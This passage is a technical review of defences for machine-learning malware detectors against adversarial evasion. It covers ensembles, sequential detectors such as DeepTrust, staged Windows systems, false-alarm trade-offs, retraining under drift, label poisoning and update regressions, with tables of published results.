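$$J_{\text{ens}} = J+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{l} J_i$$

Four of the networks each train on examples from a different version of PGD, and $J_i$ is the loss of network $i$ on its own examples. The fifth network trains on unaltered files. γ sets how much these losses count. After trying several values, Li and Li chose γ = 1 for the Drebin apps and γ = 0.1 for the Androzoo apps.

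An optimiser also learns the weights while the networks are held fixed. It moves the weights in the direction that lowers $J$, then adjusts them so that none is negative and they add up to 1.

### What the ensemble theorem allows

Li and Li support their design with a theorem about an ensemble's error on adversarial examples. They compare each network's logits with those of an imaginary ideal network and average the squared differences. If the networks' errors are not negatively correlated, then

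$$\text{Error}_{\text{ensemble}}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{Error}_{\text{best}}}{l},$$

where $\text{Error}_{\text{best}}$ is the error of the best single network.

The theorem gives the lowest error an ensemble could have. It permits an improvement without promising one. With three networks that each have an error of 0.09, the bound is 0.03. To see where the ensemble actually ends up, suppose that the errors average zero, that every pair of networks has the same correlation ρ, and that the weights are equal. The ensemble's error is then

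$$0.09\times\frac{1+2\rho}{3}.$$

This equals 0.03 if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 0.06 if ρ is 0.5. If the networks always make the same errors (ρ = 1), it is 0.09, the same as for a single network.

A smaller logit error also does not guarantee more correct verdicts. A network that is more confident than the ideal network that a malicious file is malicious has a logit error but still gives the right verdict. The proof has a gap too, because it needs the average product of two networks' errors to be non-negative, while the stated condition covers only the product of their average errors.

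Li and Li measured how strongly the logits of their five networks were correlated on attacked Drebin malware. Under mimicry, the average correlation was 0.40 for the basic joint ensemble and 0.56 for the version with individual losses. Under their strongest mixture of attacks, the averages were 0.18 and 0.39. The individual losses, which were supposed to make the networks more different, thus seem to have made them more alike, although the correlations varied widely between pairs.

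Adapted to five networks, the formula above predicts that averaging would reduce the error to 34% of a single network's at a correlation of 0.18, and to 51% at 0.39. The basic ensemble, with its lower correlation, should therefore have gained more from averaging. But under that attack it detected 36.1% of the malware, while the version with individual losses detected 51.0%. The individual losses probably made each network better at resisting attacks, which outweighed the loss of variety.

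### Opposite results on two datasets

The table compares both ensembles with the single network that Li and Li trained on the same mixture of attacks. It gives the percentage of 800 malware samples that each model still detected. "Diversified" refers to the ensemble with individual losses.

| Attack | Drebin: single | Drebin: joint | Drebin: diversified | Androzoo: single | Androzoo: joint | Androzoo: diversified |
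|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-norm PGD | 90.1 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Infinity-norm PGD | 72.4 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 52.4 | 92.1 | 88.1 |
| Mixture of all four | 71.1 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 42.3 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Repeated mixture | 65.1 | 38.3 | 52.8 | 29.8 | 59.6 | 72.8 |
| Mimicry with 30 benign apps | 80.4 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 22.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 |

Under the repeated mixture, the single network did better than the ensembles on Drebin by 12 to 27 percentage points, but the ensembles did better on Androzoo by 30 to 43 points.

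Li and Li conclude that ensembles improve robustness when their base models are already robust enough. The theorem is consistent with this, since an ensemble of networks with huge errors can still have a huge error. But they do not report how robust the five networks were individually, so readers cannot check the claim directly. The nearest available comparison, with a single network trained on the same attacks, suggests the opposite, because the ensembles did worse than that network on the dataset where it was strong and better where it was weak. This comparison is imperfect, since the single network was not one of the five. Still, if base models can be called "robust enough" only after the ensemble has succeeded, developers cannot use the conclusion to decide whether to build one.

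Attack length may explain part of the pattern. When the mixture was repeated rather than run once, the single network lost 6 percentage points on Drebin and the joint ensemble lost 33. On Androzoo, they lost 12.5 and 24 points. Li and Li also found that the joint ensemble did better than the single network under short gradient-based attacks and worse under long ones. Some of the ensemble's apparent strength may therefore have come from attacks taking longer to succeed against it. Stronger searches greatly reduced the measured robustness of single networks in 2025, and they could also shrink the ensembles' lead on Androzoo.

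The ensembles have a more consistent advantage when the attacker cannot target them directly. Li and Li tested each of their six models on malware altered to evade the other five. With the strongest mixture of attacks, the single network detected 94.2% of this malware on Drebin and 85.6% on Androzoo. The joint ensemble detected 97.3% and 93.9%, and the diversified one 96.9% and 97.2%.

Attackers can also use a hardened ensemble as a substitute model. Li and Li altered 800 malicious apps by running their strongest mixture of attacks against the diversified ensemble, then submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners. Most of the altered apps triggered fewer than 25 scanners, whereas about 99% of the originals had triggered at least 24. No app evaded every scanner, and Kaspersky, ESET and F-Secure caught nearly all of them. Many of the altered apps were probably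 broken. Of eight that Li and Li could check in an emulator, three ran, two installed but failed to run and three would not install.

### Separately hardened models that see different features

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, combined separately hardened networks, each using a random subset of the features. If each of five networks uses half the features, for example, a feature that an attacker adds reaches only two or three of them on average. The ensemble averages the networks' output probabilities with equal weight.

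Each network trains against an Adam-based version of PGD that starts from several random points near the original file and keeps the result with the highest loss. Each network also includes a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the original features from altered ones. This is meant to make the classifier less sensitive to the attacker's changes.

On Drebin apps, the ensemble correctly classified an average of 98.49% of adversarial examples under eleven grey-box attacks and 89.14% under nine white-box attacks. Adversarial training and the autoencoder had left the networks weak against white-box attacks that change one feature at a time. Adding the ensemble improved overall robustness but reduced the protection that adversarial training had provided against three versions of PGD, including the Adam-based one used in training.

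The framework also won the AICS'2019 malware classification challenge, in which participants knew neither the attacks nor the names of the features. A five-network version classified 76.02% of the challenge's adversarial examples correctly. Li and colleagues regard the gap between this figure and the Drebin results as evidence of how much it helps to know the attack. Knowing the attack probably explains part of the gap, but the challenge also used different data, and the defenders did not know which changes would preserve a program's behaviour, so they could train only on small changes of any kind. The 76.02% is still the best guide in this study to how the design performs against attacks its developers had not seen.

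### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*CARE* adds an attacker who learns which combination of attacks works best against a particular model. The attacker weights each attack, adds up the weighted changes and tests the result, then chooses the next set of weights using Bayesian optimisation, which needs few trials. On the network-traffic data, 19 trials were enough to find a combination that succeeded 99.5% of the time. This adaptive attack evaded each plain ensemble more than half the time on every dataset tested.

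Zhang and colleagues also use "ensemble" for a group of attacks, so some of their "ensemble adversarial training" trains a single model against several attacks. They compared three methods: averaging the losses from all the attacks, keeping only the highest loss, and using Bayesian optimisation to weight the attacks so as to maximise the share of samples on which every attack fails.

The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that each model stopped on Bodmas, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs described by 100 features.

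| Attack | Average of the losses | Highest loss | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step (FGSM) | 14.7 | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| Changes to the most influential features (JSMA) | 32.1 | 27.0 | 99.1 |
| Random walk along the decision boundary | 98.2 | 0.6 | 98.2 |
| Adaptive combination | 14.7 | 0.6 | 91.0 |

Both older methods remained vulnerable to an attack that nearly always worked, while the model with optimised weights had no such weakness. Testing the older methods with only other attacks would have missed the problem.

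However, the adaptive attack was a less demanding test than its name suggests. For every model and dataset in this comparison, it did only as well as the most successful single attack, so the attacker gained nothing by combining attacks. An attacker who picked the best attack for each sample would do at least as well. The 91.0% therefore measures resistance to a short list of known attacks, which the optimiser had apparently also used to choose the training weights. The attacks altered feature vectors, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee.

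They also tested Tramèr's approach of training on examples made against other models. Models trained on examples made against a single network stopped about 80% of attacks transferred from substitute models, compared with more than 95% when the examples were made against an ensemble. This supports using several source models when the main threat is an attacker without access to the detector, but it does not show how well the approach works when the attacker can target the finished model directly.

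### DeepTrust asks its networks in turn

DeepTrust, which won the feature-space track of an Android malware competition in 2025, arranges its networks in a sequence instead of averaging their scores. The idea is that an average gives an attacker one smooth score to lower, whereas a sequence can switch from one network to another during the attack.

DeepTrust has two networks of the same size. The strong one trained on examples with up to 100 changed features, and the weak one on examples with up to 75. The strong network also learned from labels halfway between the true label and a random forest's score. For example, if the forest gave a malicious app a score of 0.6, the network's target was 0.8 instead of 1.

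DeepTrust classifies an app as malicious if the strong network gives it a score of at least 0.78. Otherwise, it uses the weak network and classifies the app as malicious if that score is at least 0.5. If both scores are below these thresholds, an anomaly detector determines whether to accept the weak network's benign classification. If the detector rejects it, DeepTrust uses the strong network's score again, this time with a threshold of 0.5. The result for an app that scores 0.7 on the strong network and 0.3 on the weak one therefore depends on the anomaly detector. An app that scores below 0.5 on both is always classified as benign.

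The third stage reuses a score that DeepTrust has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. This reuse also means an attacker has to evade two networks rather than three.

Competitors trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and a detector could flag at most 1% of the benign apps. The attacker knew the detector's features, saw its scores and could query it without limit. The table gives the results in per cent.

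| Detector | False positive rate | Malware caught, no attack | Up to 25 changes | Up to 50 changes | Up to 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 |
| Strong network alone | 1.70 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| Weak network alone | 0.44 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Drebin | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

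On malware altered with 100 changes, DeepTrust caught 3.7 times as many samples as SecSVM, the next-best entry, but still missed four out of five.

The strong network alone flagged too many benign apps to qualify. It caught more malware than DeepTrust after 25 changes, but less after 50 or 100. Since DeepTrust also raised fewer false alarms, its sequence seems to help against larger attacks.

A separate experiment combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, either by averaging their scores or by running them in sequence. The first network, trained on malware with up to 75 changes, caught 31.4% of malware with 25 changes on its own. Averaging the scores reduced this to 21.3%, while running the networks in sequence raised it to 40.1%.

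The comparison favours the sequence because it flagged benign apps more often than the other two detectors. Its false positive rate was 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for the hardened network and 0.52% for the average. In effect, the sequence labels an app malicious if either network gives it a score of at least 0.5, so it always flags at least as many apps as either network would alone, including benign ones. A developer could also make the hardened network catch more malware just by lowering its threshold. The published figures for one other pair cannot have come from the sequence's rule, because they show the pair flagging fewer benign apps than one of its members.

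For the three pairs whose figures do fit the rule, the gain from the sequence was larger when the two networks' outputs were less correlated. The gain was 2.9 percentage points at a correlation of 0.97, 5.8 points at 0.93 and 8.7 points at 0.82. This agrees with DeepTrust's central idea that the networks should differ, but there are only three pairs, and the false positive rates differed here too.

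In another track, the attacker altered working apps without knowing the detector or its features. DeepTrust, which was not an official entrant in that track, caught 77.7% of the altered malware, nearly the same share as without an attack, while the best official entrant caught 35.8%. The competition did not include an attacker with full access to both networks, who could search for changes that lower both scores at once. Part of DeepTrust's advantage may therefore come from its scores being hard to interpret, and McFadden and colleagues warn against mistaking that for robustness.

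### A compound Windows detector without adversarial training

Antivirus products also combine different kinds of analysis. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open system of this kind, OBELISK, to measure how its stages interact (*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*). None of its models were adversarially trained, so the results show the effect of staging alone.

OBELISK first compares files with 236 malware signatures and a list of known Windows files. A static model made of 1,000 decision trees examines the rest. The last stage runs a file in an emulator, which imitates Windows, and a neural network reads the resulting report. Extracting the static features takes about 0.26 seconds per file, while emulation takes about 8.1 seconds.

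In the standard version, the static model ends the analysis only if it classifies a file as malicious, so every file it classifies as benign goes on to the emulator. Emulating 100,000 unfamiliar benign files at that speed would take more than nine days.

In the faster versions, the static model can also classify files as benign without the emulator. A threshold δ sets how close to 0 or 1 a file's score must be for this model to classify it alone. With δ = 0.037, the model labels files scoring below 0.037 benign and those above 0.963 malicious, and only the rest go to the emulator. This makes analysis about ten times faster than in the standard version, which takes more than four seconds per file on average.

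The same filter can reduce the amount of training data needed. With the largest δ, training the neural network requires reports on only 3,373 uncertain files instead of 67,611. At 8.1 seconds each, generating the reports takes under eight hours instead of about 152. The resulting system still catches about 96% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

Ponte and colleagues then attacked 37 configurations with malware that contained either added sections from benign programs or extra bytes at the end. They designed the malware to evade the signatures, the static model or a substitute, depending on how much the attacker knew, and tested it on the complete system. The standard version was the most robust in almost every case. The versions that filtered both training and analysis were the least robust, but with a moderate δ of about 0.003, their average detection rate on attacked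 malware was still within 10 percentage points of the standard version's.

Filtering helps attackers because the system accepts altered malware without running it if it scores below δ on the static model. The emulator stage was also less useful when it had trained on less data. The version trained on only 3,373 reports stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

Signatures were surprisingly effective against attackers who did not know them, stopping about 75% of the attacks in the standard version. They stopped only about 25% once attackers avoided the content that triggers them. These attacks did not use feedback from the complete system, because waiting for the emulator after each attempt would have taken too long. An attacker with more time would do at least as well, so the measured robustness is an upper limit.

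DeepTrust accepts an app as benign only after both networks have examined it, and OBELISK's standard version likewise accepts a file only after all its stages have. The faster versions of OBELISK accept files as benign after the static model alone. This saves most of the work on an ordinary computer, where almost all files are benign, but it makes the static model the only obstacle for some attacks. Stopping early only for malware would save little there, though it gives attackers no new way to evade detection. Adversarial training would be most useful in the static model of those faster versions, but Ponte and colleagues did not test this.

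### The cost of more models

Joint hardening increases the computation needed for the inner maximisation. Each gradient step of Li and Li's mixture passes through five networks, so the attacks need roughly five times as much computation as for one network. This is still practical because networks of this size, with two layers of 160 neurons, run quickly.

Each extra model takes far more computation to train when the training uses working programs. Lucas and colleagues suggested an ensemble of specialised raw-byte detectors. By their estimates, training the most robust IPR, Disp and Kreuk models would take about 40 million CPU-seconds in total. That is 2.7 times as much as for the one model they trained on all three attacks. Nobody has yet shown that the ensemble would be more robust. The rule for combining the models would also matter. Averaging their scores could let an attacker evade detection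 by fooling one model badly, while flagging a file whenever any model does could triple the false alarms.

A team can train separately hardened models in parallel and replace one without retraining the others. It still has to attack the combined detector after every replacement, because tests of the individual models do not show whether one altered file can evade them all. A full set of attacks on a raw-byte detector takes about 1.2 million seconds, so testing three such models and then their combination would take close to five million seconds, or 56 days on one processor.

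Choosing the combination also takes computation. Optimising the weights in *CARE* requires a new round of adversarial training for every set tried. DeepTrust's developers searched separately for the network's layout, its adversarial training settings and its softened labels, then picked the final pair and adjusted the thresholds by hand. The training itself took little computation because their faster method uses each batch several times in a row and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data, which kept the number of parameter updates about the same as in ordinary training.

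## Effects on unmodified files, and repeated retraining

Hardening a detector can change its verdicts on files that nobody has altered to evade it. Developers also have to keep updating the detector as software changes, and an updated version can miss malware that the previous version detected.

### Why hardening can cause false alarms

A model that learns to flag disguised malware may also start to flag the benign files that the malware resembles.

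If a model cannot distinguish between the files in one small region of the feature space, it minimizes logarithmic loss by giving them all a score equal to the fraction that are malicious. If the region contains 40 benign files and one malicious file, that score is 1/41, or about 2%, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them. If adversarial training adds 59 disguised malware samples, the score rises to 60/100, and the detector flags all 40 benign files as well as the malicious file it used to miss. With only 15 disguised samples, the score would be 16/56, or 29%, and the detector would still flag none of the files.

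Al-Dujaili and colleagues observed both effects in 2018 and explained them similarly. Training with randomised rounding raised the false positive rate from 8.2% to 11.8% and lowered the share of missed malware from 8.1% to 5.7%. In their test set of 3,800 benign and 3,800 malicious files, that is about 137 more false alarms and 91 more malicious files caught.

Adversarial training did not always increase false alarms in their other models. Training with several-bit steps left the false positive rate unchanged, and the Grosse method lowered it to 4.3% but raised the share of missed malware to 14.0%. They suggest that the Grosse method behaves differently because it only raises the output of the "benign" neuron and ignores the "malicious" one. Its examples therefore do not always lie where the model is unsure that a file is malicious.

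### False alarms at a fixed threshold

The 2020 Android experiments with a mixture of attacks started from a much lower false positive rate, so the increase is easier to see. The table gives error rates on unmodified apps, in per cent.

| Training | Drebin: false positives | Drebin: missed malware | Androzoo: false positives | Androzoo: missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 0.32 | 3.72 | 0.48 | 2.74 |
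| Randomised rounding | 2.45 | 2.74 | 0.66 | 2.05 |
| Adam PGD | 1.45 | 3.27 | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Mixture of attacks, one network | 3.66 | 1.59 | 2.13 | 1.32 |
| Mixture of attacks, joint ensemble | 4.96 | 1.59 | 4.32 | 1.45 |
| Mixture of attacks, diversified ensemble | 3.69 | 1.95 | 3.65 | 1.57 |

Every hardened model missed less malware and raised more false alarms than the ordinary network. The joint ensemble had the highest false positive rate on both datasets but caught no more unmodified malware than the single network trained on the same attacks.

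At the Drebin rates, a million benign apps would trigger 3,200 false alarms with the ordinary network, 36,600 with the single network trained on the mixture and 49,600 with the joint ensemble. If there were also 1,000 malicious apps, the ordinary network would catch about 963 of them and the single hardened network about 984. Switching from the ordinary network to the hardened one would add 21 detections and 33,400 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 23% to under 3%.

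The 2020 paper describes the rise in false positives as a small side effect. The rise looks smaller in the test set, where more than one app in ten was malicious, than it would on an ordinary phone. A developer could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the model would then miss more malware, including some of the disguised malware it had learned to catch. The robustness measured in these experiments therefore applies to detectors that raise far more false alarms than antivirus vendors usually accept.

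### Missed malware at a fixed false positive rate

In the 2023 experiments on MalConv, the researchers reset each model's threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, so any harm to performance on unmodified files appears as a lower TPR. The original model's TPR was 96.1%. The table shows how TPR changed during adversarial training, with the Disp and IPR figures averaged over the four iteration caps.

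| Training attack | TPR after 10,000 batches (%) | After 25,000 batches (%) | After 55,000 batches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 92.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Disp | 89.8 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Kreuk, 1% budget | 84.4 | 87.0 | 90.1 |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk together | 83.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 |

After a full epoch, training on IPR or Disp had lowered the TPR by only about one percentage point. But a fall from 96.1% to 94.8% means the detector misses 5.2% of malware instead of 3.9%, which is a third more. Running more attack iterations per example made almost no difference to the final TPR, which stayed between 94.6% and 95.0% for Disp and between 95.2% and 95.7% for IPR.

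Kreuk training did more damage, cutting the TPR to 17% when it used all three budgets. The researchers suspect that larger changes shift the training data further from real programs. The Disp results fit this explanation, though the difference is small. Training on the 1% budget alone gave a TPR of 95.5%, compared with 95.0% when the larger budgets were included.

The TPR probably drops early because the first attacks succeed most often. A successful attack produces a large loss, which changes the model's parameters a lot. The researchers think this is probably why Disp, which succeeds more often than IPR, lowered the TPR more. As the model learns to resist the attacks, their losses shrink, so the unmodified half of each batch presumably has more influence and the model relearns what it had lost. The TPR was still recovering when training ended, so a longer run might have raised it further.

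A change in the scores of a few benign files can have a large effect on this measure. The test set contained 13,926 benign files, so the threshold lies at a score that only about 14 of them exceed. If training gives a few dozen more benign files very high scores, the threshold has to rise above most of them. The detector then misses any malware that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

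Training with GreedyBlock largely avoided this loss, and the most robust model Lucas and colleagues trained this way kept a TPR of 96%. One likely reason is that they altered only one file in each batch instead of half the files. As in the worked example above, a region with fewer disguised samples is less likely to change its label.

The method worked less well with some combinations of settings. Of the 375 models in the GreedyBlock experiment, 129 had a true positive rate below 80%, although some used very high dropout, which could explain their poor results. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms and missed malware for each hardened model, even when the training method has worked well before.

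### Retraining as software changes

Developers have to update a detector regularly because of concept drift. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, cite an estimate of about 450,000 new malware samples a day and argue that retraining on all old and new files soon becomes impractical. A model retrained only on new files tends to lose what it learned from the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

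Continual learning methods update a model without retraining it on the full dataset. Some store a selection of old files and mix them with the new ones. Others penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier files.

Adversarial training adds computation to each update, because the developer has to generate new adversarial examples and then test the retrained model with strong attacks, as was done every month for the 2026 drift-adaptive detector. For the MalConv model trained on IPR, Disp and Kreuk, generating the examples takes about 15 million seconds of processor time, and a full set of test attacks takes about 1.2 million. Twelve updates a year would take about six years of processor time, or 16 days on 140 workers.

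Lucas and colleagues point out that faster training would make it easier to keep a robust model up to date. Their best GreedyBlock model took almost 11 days to train on one server, so a small team could retrain it every month. Running all the test attacks on a single processor would take roughly another 14 days, leaving little time in the month to compare models or repeat a failed run.

### Retraining once and retraining repeatedly

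Attackers can also adapt to a newly hardened model before any new malware family appears. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, compared adversarial retraining with a repeated version of it. They describe the interaction between attacker and defender as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the solution of one problem depends on the solution of another:

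$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*(\theta)),y\big),\qquad \delta^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S(x)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that keep the program working, and $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the attacker's best change against a model with parameters $\theta$. The defender chooses $\theta$ knowing that the attacker will respond. The attacker's loss $L_{\text{atk}}$ can differ from the defender's loss $L$. If they are the same, the problem reduces to the min-max formula of adversarial training.

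The researchers approximated the solution in rounds, beginning with a trained random forest. In each round, they attacked the current forest, starting from the original malware, then added the successful adversarial samples to the training data and trained a new forest. They kept the samples from all earlier rounds in the training set. Retraining once stops after the first round, while the bilevel method continues until the attack finds almost nothing new.

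The attack was MAB-Malware, which learns by trial and error which changes to a Windows program help it evade detection. It can add benign content, rename sections or replace instructions with equivalent ones, and it then removes unnecessary changes. The researchers chose three malware families that this attack could disguise easily and trained a separate forest for each.

| Malware family | Evasion with no adversarial examples (%) | Evasion after retraining once (%) | Evasion after repeated retraining (%) | Adversarial samples accumulated |
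|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83 | 6.25 | 0 | 278 |
| Strab | 77.36 | 45.28 | 1.89 | 371 |
| DCRat | 96.00 | 90.00 | 0 | 465 |

A single round of retraining worked well for Mokes but barely helped for DCRat. The number of adversarial samples found in each round helps explain the difference. For DCRat, the attack produced 155 samples in each of three consecutive rounds before it stopped succeeding. After retraining on the first 155, the forest recognised one set of modifications, but the attack found others. For Mokes, the attack produced 130 and 139 samples in the first two rounds but only 5 and 4 in the next two.

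Repeated retraining did not reduce accuracy on unmodified files. Accuracy stayed at 100% for Mokes and rose from 98% to 100% for DCRat and from 90% to 98% for Strab. The adversarial samples may have helped simply by adding training data, since the researchers used only 250 malicious and 250 benign files per family.

The tests were very small, however. The Strab percentages are consistent with a test set of 53 malicious and 47 benign files, in which false alarms fell from four to one. A set of that size cannot show whether a detector meets a false positive rate of 0.1%. The evasion rates are also very uncertain, because an attack that fails on all of about 50 files could still have a true success rate as high as 6%.

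Jurečková and colleagues also report that the attack needed an average of 3,118 queries to evade the final Strab model, compared with 31 for the original. The 3,118 figure apparently comes from a single program, since an evasion rate of 1.89% corresponds to one file out of 53.

The results are good evidence that developers should attack a retrained model again rather than assume one round was enough. They don't show whether the model would resist other attacks, because MAB-Malware generated both the training and the test samples. The researchers also limited the data to keep the repeated attacks manageable, so it is unclear how much computation the method would need for a detector covering hundreds of families.

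### Adversarial samples and new malware campaigns

Adversarial samples are disguised versions of malware that the defender already has. The disguise preserves the program's behaviour, so the samples cannot cover a new campaign whose malware works differently. *Phantomware* gives the example of a ransomware family that used to encrypt files directly but starts injecting code into another process to do it.

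The study simulated the start of a campaign using 57 families of Windows malware. For each family, it trained MalConv on only five samples from that family and on malware from all the others, then tested it on the family's ten most recent samples. MalConv detected all ten for 34 families and missed 60 of the 570 samples overall.

For the 23 families with missed samples, the study compared two ways of fine-tuning the model. One used adversarial samples from eleven attacks on the five known programs. These attacks produced an unpredictable number of samples, from 2 to 155 per family across the whole experiment. Many of the samples were also close to the original malware, so they gave the model little information about new variants.

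The alternative method generates no programs. It takes the internal representation $g$ of a benign file and shifts it towards the malware family:

$$\tilde m = g+\alpha\Delta$$

The vector Δ points from the average benign file to the average malicious one and gives more weight to the numbers that best separate the two groups. The factor α is a random value between 0.1 and 1. For example, if a benign file has the representation (1, 2), Δ is (4, −1) and α is 0.5, the synthetic malware is (3, 1.5). The benign starting points lie either close to the malware or at the edges of the benign population.

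With 50 such vectors per family, the fine-tuned models detected 558 of the 570 samples, up from 510. Using 500 vectors brought no further improvement. Choosing the benign starting points took about six minutes, compared with about 655 minutes for the eleven attacks.

Adversarial samples did nearly as well for most families but clearly worse for five. They can help against new variants, but a developer with only a few samples cannot predict whether they will. The study's strongest evidence is against relying on a single attack, because an attack that was useful for one family often produced little or nothing of use for another.

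Both methods also increased false alarms. The original model's false positive rate was below 1%, but the models trained on synthetic vectors had rates of 1% to 8%, and those trained on adversarial samples exceeded 10% for three families. Giving the synthetic vectors more weight in training increased both detection and false alarms.

The study did not compare the models at equal false positive rates. Lowering the original model's threshold would also have caught more malware, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better training data. At the false positive rates vendors use, the gain could be much smaller.

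### Mislabelled adversarial samples

When a defender disguises known malware, the correct label is certain. Labels for files collected from the internet are less reliable, because developers often assign them automatically using the verdicts of existing scanners. If disguised malware evades those scanners, it can enter the training data labeled as benign, and the next model can learn to classify malware with the same disguise as benign.

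*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* measured this risk with boosted decision trees. The researchers added adversarial samples to the training data in amounts from 0.1% to 20%, and labelled anywhere from none to all of them as benign. They trained 99 models on each of two datasets, then counted how many other adversarial samples each model classified as benign.

On the dataset organised by malware family, the model trained without added samples had an evasion rate of 26.1%. The rate rose to 92.8% when fully mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training data. The F1 score on unmodified files was 0.9960 in both cases, so a developer who tested only those files would not have noticed the problem.

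Mislabelled samples probably have such a large effect because many disguises share features that are rare in other files. A few wrong labels may then teach the model that those features indicate benign software, while the rest of the training data does little to correct this error.

The increase may be smaller for a detector trained on more varied malware. The family dataset contained many similar samples, and a model trained on it detected only 27.5% of the malware in the other dataset, which is more diverse and organised by malware type. On that more diverse dataset, 72.9% of adversarial samples evaded the model even without poisoning, so the evasion rate had less room to rise.

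Adding correctly labelled samples made both models harder to evade. Even when 10% of the labels were wrong, the added samples generally did more good than harm. When 20% were wrong, they made the family model easier to evade but still helped the type model.

Strict labelling rules reduce the danger. In several datasets in this field, a file counts as benign only if no scanner on VirusTotal flags it. But the evasive set in EMBER2024 contains 6,315 malicious files that initially passed this test. Developers can reduce the risk further by waiting before they trust a benign label and by testing each updated model on known malware that has been disguised.

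### Updates that lose earlier detections

An update can improve a detector on average and still make it miss malware that the previous version caught. A change from a correct to an incorrect verdict is called a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of model updates in general, defines the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test samples that change in this way. The positive flip rate (PFR) is the share that changes from incorrect to correct.

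Ghiani and colleagues use the two rates to separate lost detections from the overall change in accuracy:

$$\text{loss of accuracy}=\text{NFR}-\text{PFR}$$

Suppose a developer tests an update on 1,000 malicious apps. The new model catches 60 that the old one missed but misses 40 that the old one caught. The detection rate rises by two percentage points, yet 40 known threats can get through again. These losses can matter in practice because old Android malware often returns with slight modifications, which signatures may fail to recognise.

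They tested several continual-learning methods on three Android datasets. After some updates, between 3% and 6% of malware went from detected to missed, even where the methods limited the average loss. They reduced the problem with a penalty from the 2020 study, which they added to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\big[\alpha+\beta\cdot\mathbf{1}(f_{\text{old}}(x)=y)\big]\cdot\tfrac12\,\lVert f(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

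The last factor measures how far the new model's output has moved from the old model's. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the old model classified the file correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, for example, the penalty for a change on a file that the old model got right is six times the penalty for the same change on a file that it got wrong. The weight λ scales the whole penalty. The penalty roughly halved the number of negative flips in the best cases and mostly kept detection competitive.

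After an update, an adversarially trained detector can also lose its resistance to disguised versions of a file while still detecting the original. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip. A developer can look for these losses by running attacks on both versions of the detector, starting from the same malware files, and comparing the results file by file. An average attack success rate would hide them, just as average accuracy hides lost detections.

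Another option is to leave the existing detector unchanged and add a second one. *Phantomware* describes EXE-scanner, a model that Kozák and others presented in 2025 and trained only on adversarial examples. It checks files that the main detector has accepted, so it can add false alarms but cannot remove detections. It raised the detection rate from 91% to more than 97%, but its training and test samples came from the same attacks.
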